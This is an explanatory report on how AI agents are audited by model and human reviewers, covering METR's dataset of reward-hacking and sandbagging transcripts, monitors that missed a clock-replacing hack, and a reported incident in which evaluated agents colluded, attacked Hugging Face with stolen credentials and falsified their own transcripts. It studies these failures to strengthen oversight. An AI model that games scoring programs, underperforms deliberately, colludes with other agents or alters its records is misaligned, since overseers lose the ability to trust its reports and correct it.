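Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, in which the lowest of three grades decides, rates evidence from 0 to 3. An agent's own account gets a 0. Logs that the agent's provider controls get a 1, because the provider can rewrite them but the agent can't. Signed records get a 2 if outsiders can detect any later change. They get a 3 if they also come from a protected computing environment that prevents the provider from inventing them.

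Suppose a company's internal audit team checks a purchasing agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The team gets a 1 for control, a 0 for shared components and a 1 for evidence, so the audit gets a 0 overall, the lowest of the three grades. An outside firm hired by the company gets a 2 overall if it uses another developer's model, a fixed program to match invoices, and records from a protected environment. Its control grade limits the overall grade to 2 because the company it audits is paying for the work.

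Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that the internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They base this figure on assumptions, not measurements. They assume that the second agent shares nearly all the first one's blind spots and that the team reports what it finds 60% of the time.

The evidence grade also leaves out how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that monitored public web addresses and had to discard 74 readings because they stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature can prove that nobody altered such a reading, but the reading may still cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out. A wrong conclusion in a record can mislead an auditor even if the record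 is complete and tamper-proof, as the suspected origins in Arslan's reports did.

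## Model auditors on long records of agent work

Suppose the shop now lets an agent handle refund claims by itself. Each claim leaves a *transcript*, a record of everything the agent read, wrote and did, sometimes including its reasoning. After 100,000 claims, nobody can read all the transcripts. The shop now also wants to know whether the agent did anything forbidden while handling a claim, such as changing a delivery date so that a valid claim would fail.

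### How a model audits a transcript

Someone first has to define misconduct. In the tests behind *MALT* (2025), a dataset from the agent-evaluation organisation METR, the auditor's prompt for cheating lists acts that count, such as modifying the scoring program or rewriting tests to make them easier, and acts that don't, such as using approximations that the task allows. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a more elaborate process, in which Claude Fable drafted a definition, a decision procedure and a threshold for "severe" cases, and the researchers revised them after a trial on 100 random runs. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the severe cases as a sceptic.

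A transcript can be too long for the auditor's context window, so METR cuts it into chunks and puts the first five messages, which describe the task, in front of each. The auditor gives each chunk a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. An action may look harmless if the instruction that forbade it is in another chunk. Longer transcripts are also more likely to cause a false alarm. If each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole transcript, the auditor will flag 39% of harmless transcripts that have 50 chunks.

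The developer then chooses the score at which a case goes to a human auditor. METR based this threshold on what its staff could handle, which it estimated was a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR built MALT to test how well its auditors detect reward hacking, such as changing the scoring program, and *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks.

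| Transcripts | Number | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | METR found them in ordinary runs, and people confirmed them |
| Giving up early, hard-coded answers and similar behaviour | 81 | METR found them in ordinary runs, and people confirmed them |
| Sandbagging and related behaviour | 1,505 | METR instructed a model to behave this way |
| Harmless, reviewed | 1,014 | People checked them |
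| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | Nobody checked them, and METR expects about 6% of the labels to be wrong |

The first two rows overlap slightly because a transcript can have several labels. METR tested its auditors only on transcripts that people had reviewed. The best auditor, GPT-5, had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the highest detection rates were 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. The 87% figure is based on only about 100 cases, so its margin of error is six or seven points either way.

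Hiding the agent's reasoning from the auditor made little difference to how well it detected reward hacking but made it worse at detecting sandbagging. METR suspects this is because cheating usually leaves evidence, such as altered code, while deliberate failure can look like honest failure. Making the reasoning vaguer or mixing several languages into it had little effect. METR also tried replacing the single score with the share of yes votes among several yes-or-no votes, but this cost more and was not meaningfully better.

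#### Where the sandbagging came from

METR looked for natural sandbagging and found none, apart from a few runs where a model gave up early, possibly for innocent reasons. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, refuse them, imitate a weaker model or otherwise hold back. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 remove the mentions. After editing, one passage reads "I want to sabotage this task", which is an easy clue for any auditor that can see the reasoning.

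A model that sandbags without being told to may be harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably distinguish those models from harmless ones.

The different kinds of behaviour in the dataset also come largely from different models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the induced sandbagging, and OpenAI's o3 produced more than 40% of the reward hacking. The auditors may therefore have been partly detecting differences in how the models write. The results don't show that this happened, but a false alarm rate measured almost entirely on two models' harmless transcripts may not hold for other models.

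#### Cases the auditors missed

Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one, an agent had to make a program run faster. Instead, it replaced the clock that the scoring program used, so that every run appeared to take a thousandth of its real time. A comment in the code described the trick. The auditor, o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR's auditors also missed a few obvious cases during its evaluation of GPT-5, and METR found those cases by other means.

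A lower threshold would not have caught the altered clock, because it scored 0, the lowest possible score. This problem is common because the auditors gave few scores between the two extremes, though GPT-5 used the middle of the scale more than the others.

The headline figures also come from an easier task than the one a developer faces. METR asked the auditors to separate one kind of misconduct from harmless work. When it added transcripts with other kinds of misconduct, performance fell, especially for reward hacking, because the auditors often confused it with sandbagging. METR thinks a more specific prompt could reduce this confusion.

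### A rerun with newer models

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) reported a pilot that repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

In one case that every auditor caught, o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem in Rust. It noticed that it shared a software library with the scoring program and edited the library so that every submission would pass. o3 described the plan openly in its reasoning.

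The result for reward hacking is clearly better than METR's 87%, while the result for sandbagging has hardly moved from 78%. One possible explanation is that a stronger auditor can spot an altered clock that a weaker one missed, but an agent that fails on purpose may leave nothing in the transcript to find. METR had published 7,179 of the transcripts a year earlier, so the newer models may also have been trained on some of them.

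Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt might have changed that, but they stayed close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A developer who relies on a model auditor has to plan for refusals, because software that treats a missing verdict as "nothing found" will pass every transcript the auditor refuses to label.

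### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose the shop's agent broke the rules in 1% of its 100,000 claims, and the auditor has a recall of 98% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The auditor catches 980 of the 1,000 transcripts with misconduct. It also wrongly flags 4,950 of the other 99,000, so about one in six of its 5,930 flags is real.

The proportion depends heavily on how common misconduct is, even though the auditor stays the same.

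| Share of transcripts with misconduct | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

The shop can't use a test set like MALT to work out which row applies. METR selected the transcripts partly by searching for unusual scores and suspicious words, and it warns against treating the proportions in the set as a measure of how often models misbehave.

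If misconduct occurs in 1% of transcripts, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1% for half the flags to be real. Raising the threshold for flagging a transcript would reduce false alarms, but the auditor would then miss more real cases.

### Counting cases and catching all of them

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

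The shop can estimate how common misconduct is by having a human auditor read a random 300 of the 5,930 flagged transcripts. About 50 of these would show real misconduct, which suggests that about 980 of all the flags are correct, plus or minus about 250. Dividing by the recall of 98% gives an estimate of 1,000 cases, or 1% of all claims, with a range from roughly 0.75% to 1.25%.

The estimate is accurate only if the recall figure is, and reading flagged transcripts can't reveal the cases the auditor missed. If the auditor's true recall on the shop's transcripts were 49%, the same 980 catches would imply a total of 2,000 cases.

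The shop could also skip the human auditor and correct the flag rate by calculation, as with the biased approval rate in the first section. If π is the share of transcripts with misconduct, then

0.0593 = 0.98π + 0.05(1 − π),

which gives π = 1%. But this calculation is fragile when misconduct is rare. If the auditor's false alarm rate on the shop's transcripts is really 6%, it will flag 6.92% of them, and the formula will return 2.1%. If the real rate is 4%, the formula will return a number slightly below zero. Even with 1,014 reviewed harmless transcripts, as in MALT, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. For common behaviour the problem nearly disappears. If misconduct occurred in 30% of transcripts, a false alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would move the estimate only to 30.8%.

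Even if the shop read all 5,930 flagged transcripts, it would still miss 20 cases, which are among the 94,070 transcripts that the auditor passed. Someone reading those at random would find about one case in every 4,700 transcripts. The missed cases also may not be typical. If an agent hid some of its misconduct, an auditor is most likely to miss those cases, and they may be the ones that matter most.

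### METR's AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research examined what the agents had done and why. They had six days at OpenAI, with access to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

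The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed subagents of their own. These analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, but only selected parts of the transcripts, mostly parts the analysts had picked out.

Much of the work consisted of twelve sweeps, each looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript piece by piece, listed the relevant entries and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. An analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators did not have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the sweeps.

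OpenAI's safety filters for cybersecurity also hindered the investigation at first. OpenAI then gave the investigators access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters, and METR calls this access crucial. An outside investigator without it might have had the same trouble as Hall and Thompson.

#### How METR checked the analysts

To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 random messages and had an analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, which suggested that few agents were missing from the data.

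An earlier version of this test shows that an analyst's failure to find something is weak evidence that it isn't there. Using a smaller set of transcripts, METR's analyst traced 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and traced 6.

The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the analysts helped to build a program that estimated the times. METR tested the program by hiding about 139,000 known times from it, one at a time, and the median error was 12 seconds. Because the known times cluster together, this test is weak evidence of the program's accuracy in stretches with few of them. METR therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Where the program had estimated the time of one of these actions, the estimate was right to within a few minutes.

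These checks worked because the raw evidence contained the answers. No such evidence could establish why an agent had joined the attack or how well the agents had cooperated, so the investigators had to read the passages themselves. Those passages were hard to understand without the millions of tokens around them.

Spot checks revealed errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects it missed other errors.

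The sweeps' results also depended on how METR defined the behaviour. A sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the record showed one command while the computer ran another. A later sweep aimed at this behaviour found it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but still missed some known cases. Estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strict the criteria were. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they show that a transcript is raw evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

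OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in its own review, the company improved its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour that the investigation had already uncovered. The improvement helps with finding more of the same behaviour in old transcripts, but it does not show how well the monitor would detect a kind of misconduct that nobody has described yet.

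#### Taking the agent's side

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

The investigators then asked a second analyst, running on the same model as the first, to review the case. It was even more lenient and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. Those agents were taking part in the attack and had no authority to approve anything.

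Arslan's auditors made a similar mistake when they adopted the suspected origins in the supply-chain reports. A transcript with the agent's reasoning contains far more material of this kind, because the agent justifies its actions at every step. Reading all of it may make the justifications seem normal, though METR did not test this explanation or measure how often the problem occurred. METR worries that its anecdotes may describe the agents' motives too charitably or make their cooperation look more impressive than it was, although changing the prompts helped somewhat.

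METR also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. It noticed no instance of this, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Some of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR thought that reading about agents working together against the rules might make an analyst more likely to do the same.

#### Whether the analysts and the agents shared a model

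About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the auditor. The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to its technical report, trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Models of similar scale can have different foundation models, and whether these two share one does not appear to be public. OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from METR's report.

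It is therefore unclear whether self-preference contributed to the analysts' leniency. Another developer's model might have been just as lenient after reading the same justifications. METR's report does not make this comparison, because the main analyses it describes used GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.6 Terra sorting messages by project. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places both models in the same family. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company, but their pilot does not answer that question.

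## What human auditors add, and what they miss

The shop's owner could also read the refund code herself. She may know less about programming than any of the models, but she wrote "within 30 days of delivery" and knows what she meant. A model auditor can flag that the phrase is unclear about parcels left with a neighbour, but only the owner can decide whether those count as delivered.

A human auditor can judge whether the worker did the right task. People also know things that nobody wrote down, such as that the warehouse often enters deliveries a day late. And they can measure how often a model auditor is wrong, as METR's staff did by labelling the MALT transcripts. But people read slowly and overlook errors too, so the shop also needs to know how far to trust its human auditors.

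### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR (2026) studied whether the projects' maintainers would accept such patches. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

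This estimate allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' pass rates were on average 24 percentage points below those of the tests, compared with 35 points before it.

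The maintainers rejected 32% of the 47 patches that had been merged earlier, which is their false alarm rate if a merge proves that a patch was good. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 13 points. Most of their objections were probably minor, since they rated these patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable. They also worked without the automated checks they normally use. Dividing by 0.68, the share they accepted, assumes that they were equally harsh on good patches from people and from models, which METR could not test.

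The maintainers rejected many patches for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch did not fix the problem or broke other code, even though the tests had passed. An auditor relying on the tests would have accepted these patches. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had a single attempt, without the chance a human developer normally has to respond to a review.

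An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found problems that tests had missed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge, including four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type errors, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The estimate is rough because the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

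Some of this knowledge is in fact written down. Both projects are well documented, so a model auditor could check a patch against their standards if a developer supplied the documents. The maintainers have a greater advantage where no document exists, or where someone has to decide whether a departure from the rules matters.

### Research that the original authors rejected

A test suite cannot check whether a research paper answers its question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. The graders gave one agent's paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

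The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. An audit that only reran the code would have found little wrong. The graders objected to what the agents concluded from the experiments. One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was prepared for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal would work, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap".

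Model auditors had noticed many of the same faults. Each agent could get an audit in a fresh context by sending its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. That subagent never recommended acceptance, and its last review of this paper also objected that the failures of six hand-designed statistics did not settle the question. Only one of the three outside reviewing tools recommended acceptance, and only for early drafts, but both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

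The graders mainly helped by naming the few faults that ruined each paper. The model reviews listed those faults too, but among many minor ones. The agents then treated all the complaints as roughly equal and added caveats when they needed to redesign the research. A person reading a model's review could do what the graders did by choosing the two or three findings that the worker has to resolve.

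The experiment doesn't show that the model reviewers were reliable. Both papers were bad, so an auditor that rejects everything would have looked just as good, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Repeating one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

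Blind review would not have removed all doubt about the human verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### When model judges agree with a model's self-description

A developer who uses more model judges and fewer people could be misled by taking agreement among the models as a sign that they are right. Contreras (2026) found a case where this could happen, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own habits, such as how often they refuse requests or add disclaimers. Three model judges rated 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

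One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who checked the self-descriptions only against model judges would have found them fairly accurate, even though the human ratings gave them little support. No judge rated models from its own developer, so ordinary self-preference doesn't explain the result.

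Random error in the human ratings lowers the second correlation, but it was still only 0.26 after correction for unreliability in both measures. A stronger reason for caution is that the pattern appeared on only one of the five traits. Averaged over all five, self-descriptions correlated at 0.13 with the judges' ratings and 0.09 with people's, so they predicted neither well. The difference on responsiveness had a *p*-value of 0.04 without correction for multiple tests. If no trait had a real difference, five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23% of the time. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive rather than established.

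### Experts working alone and experts settling disputes

People can serve as the standard for a model auditor only if they make few mistakes themselves. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for PhD-level specialists checking claims in research reports written by models. The specialists proposed research questions from their own fields and chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, including 120 with an error they had planted and verified.

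Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. They must have accepted many planted errors, even though they knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The researchers then changed the experts' job. A model agent checked every claim, and where its verdict differed from the current label, an expert compared the reasons for both and decided which was better. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The published percentages for the first round correspond to these numbers of claims.

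| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Expert's final verdict | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |

The experts alone were right on 87 claims and the agent alone on 104, but together they were right on 115. The experts usually adopted the agent's verdict when it was right and they were wrong, and usually kept their own when they were right and it was wrong. However, they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had judged wrongly. The procedure involves an expert only when there is a disagreement, so nobody had a reason to look at those claims again.

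Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as solitary labellers. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of this change in role, because the experts also spent more time on the disputed claims and each round brought a stronger agent with better evidence. No group of experts rechecked its own labels without an agent. Agents also became more accurate when they settled disputes between their own verdicts and other agents', so the improvement did not depend on having a person decide. Most of the known-answer claims were planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes models make naturally.

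Labeling all 944 claims also took more than 400 hours of expert work, or at least 25 minutes per claim. On the part used for testing, the first unaided pass took about two thirds of the experts' time. Later rounds took less time because fewer claims were in dispute, with 361 claims needing an expert in the first, 247 in the second and 182 in the third.

A team with less time can settle only some of the disputes. In a replay of the same data, experts who settled a random half of the disputes in each round reached 85.3% accuracy by the end, and those who settled three quarters reached 89.5%. Skipping disputes slowed the early improvement more than it lowered the final accuracy.

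### An explanation that arrives with the code

The experts in *DeepFact* gave their own verdict before they saw an agent's reasons. A developer reviewing an agent's code, however, usually receives it with the agent's account of what the code does and why, and reads that account first or alongside the code. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, call the resulting hazard *rationale-anchored review*, in which the reviewer checks whether the code fits the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may do this.

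Carlucci and colleagues identified this hazard with a method from industries such as aviation, which looks for ways a system can become unsafe even though every part works as designed. They mapped how a typical AI company might build and check its software with agents, and asked what would happen if the performance of several parts were only barely acceptable at the same time. In their map, the decision to merge code depends mainly on the developer's approval and on the agent's code and explanation, because the automated monitor may not report until after the merge.

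They worked from public documents, had a language model suggest some of the candidate hazards, and have not confirmed that anchored review occurs in practice. When Arslan deleted the suspected origin, the results showed that a worker's conclusion can mislead model auditors in this way, but that experiment did not include people. *DeepFact* offers a little evidence about people. Experts gave way on 4 of the 23 claims (17%) where they were right and the agent was wrong. That share might have been higher if the experts had read the agent's reasons before forming a view.

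A company could ask reviewers to read the request and the code and write down a provisional verdict before reading the agent's explanation. This takes little extra effort, though neither study compared it with reading the explanation first.

Carlucci and colleagues also describe a slower loss of independence. Agents add tests and documentation to a project, later agents read them as a guide, and human reviewers use them to judge what is normal. If the agents have a consistent bias, it gradually becomes part of the standard that people apply. In the refund example, a reviewer who has seen ten other functions count from the order date may no longer find that choice odd.

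### More work than people can read

Even an unbiased reviewer can read only a limited amount of code. In a survey described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by agents. When asked how they reviewed such code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements and 56% said they read through the changes. Only 21% had another developer look at it, and 12% used another AI tool. These answers are self-reported and don't measure how many faults each kind of review catches.

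Monitoring runs into the same limit. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the human reviewers in Anthropic's pipeline for monitoring its internal agents review about thirty summaries a week. Automated filters select those summaries, so they are not a random sample. Even if a company checked thirty randomly chosen sessions and found no problems, up to about 10% of all its sessions could still contain one.

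*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that companies should stop relying on people to inspect agents' code. It argues that human reviewers find surface problems but are unreliable at finding deep logical errors, and that waiting for their reviews will cancel out the time agents save. This is a position paper, and its conclusion goes further than its evidence. If people miss logical errors, the shop has a reason to give that part of the audit to models and tests, but the owner can still say which date she meant without reading every line of code.

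*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project in which nobody could have reviewed all the code. An operator without training in software engineering used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform that she could not have written alone, so any control she had over it could not come from reading the source. The study also cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent. If that happens widely, reviewers will gradually lose the project knowledge that makes them useful.

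### Repairs and spoils

Since people can't check everything, they have to decide which model auditor to trust and then use their own time to test it. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that the model that solves more problems by itself can be the wrong one to choose.

In one test, a model called Haiku-5-5 answered 786 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly. Two other models, which had each answered 803 of the questions correctly on their own, then read each answer with its justification and gave their own final answers. As a reviewer, one got 51 more questions right than the other.

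| Final answer from | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-5-5, without review | – | – | 786 |
| Haiku-4-5 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 | 66 | 813 |

A *repair* is a wrong answer that the reviewer corrects, and a *spoil* is a right answer that it makes wrong. The number correct after the review is

correct originals + repairs − spoils.

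The first reviewer fixed slightly more errors than the second, but it also introduced so many more new ones that the team would have done better without it. Counting only the errors each reviewer caught would have made the first look better.

Whether an auditor raises accuracy also depends on how often the worker is right. Haiku-4-5 repaired 46% of the wrong answers and spoiled 16% of the right ones. If those rates stayed the same, its reviews would raise accuracy only if the worker was right less than about 75% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini, which repaired 43% and spoiled 8%, the threshold is about 84%. An auditor that helped an older worker could therefore lower the accuracy of a newer, more accurate one, though the repair and spoil rates would probably change with the worker too.

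Human auditors' repairs and spoils can be counted the same way. In the first round of *DeepFact*, changes to the experts' labels corrected 32 errors and introduced 4. The shop can track its own staff by recording each change they make to an output and checking a sample of those changes against verified answers.

### How few verified answers can settle a choice

Verifying answers takes time or money, so Bui and Mai worked out when a team can stop. Suppose two reviewers have each given a final answer on 100 items and differ on 20. The other 80 cannot affect which reviewer is better, because on each of them both are right or both are wrong. The team checks 12 of the 20 and finds that the first reviewer leads by nine correct answers. The second can gain at most eight on the remaining items, so the first will stay ahead and the team can stop checking.

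Bui and Mai extended this rule to several reviewers and to choices that only need to be close to the best. On batches of 700 questions with four options (keep the original answer or use one of three reviewers), their method needed 223 verified answers on average to guarantee a choice within seven correct answers of the best option. Checking questions in random order took 599, and limiting those random checks to questions with some disagreement took 250. Most of the reduction therefore came from skipping questions on which everyone agreed.

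Choosing by this method also led to more correct answers on new questions than choosing the reviewer with the best solo score (79.7% vs. 76.8%). The two methods did equally well on a second task, in which a small model checked numerical reports.

Bui and Mai took the verified answers in these experiments from the question set's answer key, a program that repeated each calculation, and public measurements. They recruited no human participants. A person's judgment can replace such sources only if it is reliable, and *DeepFact* shows that an expert's first opinion may not be.

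### Forty-three agreements, thirty-five errors

A team that skips the cases where two procedures agree can learn which procedure is better, but not whether either is any good. Bui and Mai show the difference with 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. For each report, a model had to calculate the average size of the error in 56 demand forecasts. It ran a calculation and then quoted a figure. The team could publish the quoted figure or replace it with the latest result of the calculation.

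The figure the model quoted differed from the figure its calculation produced in five of the 48 reports. In one of them, the model quoted 35.77 megawatts and its calculation produced −99.36, which is impossible for an average size. The correct answer was 40.34. Both figures were also wrong in the other four reports. Matching figures are either both right or both wrong, so checking these five reports was enough to show that the two procedures gave the same number of correct answers across all 48.

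Bui and Mai then recomputed the figures in the 43 reports where the two procedures agreed, and found eight right and 35 wrong. Both figures were wrong in the other five, so each procedure was right on only eight of 48 reports. A team that checked only the disagreements would have learned that it didn't matter which figure it published, and might have published 40 wrong ones.

Agreement was a poor sign here partly because both figures came from the same model and usually from the same calculation. An auditor with its own evidence should share fewer errors with the worker, so 35 out of 43 is not a typical rate. But a team can't know its own rate without checking some of the agreed cases, and companies ordinarily send staff only the outputs that an auditor flags, while approved outputs go straight to the customer.

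### Sampling what the auditor approved

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the approved outputs. Suppose the shop's agent has decided 10,000 refund claims, and the auditor approved 9,000 of the decisions and flagged 1,000. The staff check all the flagged decisions and find 600 wrong. They also check a random sample of 300 approved decisions against the delivery dates in the courier's records and find 12 wrong.

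The estimated share of wrong decisions among those approved is 12/300, or 4%. The standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) ≈ 1.1 percentage points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 6.2%. Among all 9,000 approved decisions, the shop should expect about 360 wrong ones, with a range from 160 to 560.

This 4% is not the false acceptance rate, which counts approved errors as a share of all errors. Adding the 600 wrong decisions that the auditor flagged gives

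360 / (360 + 600) = 37.5%,

with a range from about 21% to 48%. Both figures are useful. A customer whose decision the auditor approved has a 4% chance of a wrong one, which may be tolerable. But the auditor lets through more than a third of the agent's errors, so the shop shouldn't rely on it if the agent becomes less accurate.

A sample of 300 gives only a wide range for the true error rate, and halving that range would take about 1,200 checks. Even if the staff had found no errors in the 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 90 decisions. For a rare error, such as an agent altering the delivery date in one of every thousand claims, a sample of this size would contain no cases about 74% of the time.

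The shop can check a larger share of the decisions that matter most, as Huang and colleagues did with important and risky claims, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose 900 of the approved decisions concern large refunds, and the staff check 150 of those and 150 of the other 8,100. They find nine errors among the large refunds (6%) and three among the rest (2%). Applying each rate to its whole group gives an estimate of 54 + 162 = 216 wrong decisions, or 2.4% of those approved. Dividing the 12 errors by the 300 checks would again give 4%, which is too high because large refunds make up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions.

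These estimates also assume that the people checking the sample are right. If the staff only read each decision instead of consulting the courier's records, the shop has to correct for their misses and false alarms, just as it would for a model auditor's. It can measure how often staff make each error by mixing in decisions whose right answer it already knows, as in *DeepFact*.

The result applies only to the agent and auditor that produced the sample. Carlucci and colleagues warn that when a company switches to a new model, the behaviour changes at once, but the monitoring is still set up for the old model. The shop should therefore draw a new sample of approved decisions whenever it replaces the agent or the auditor, or changes either one's instructions.
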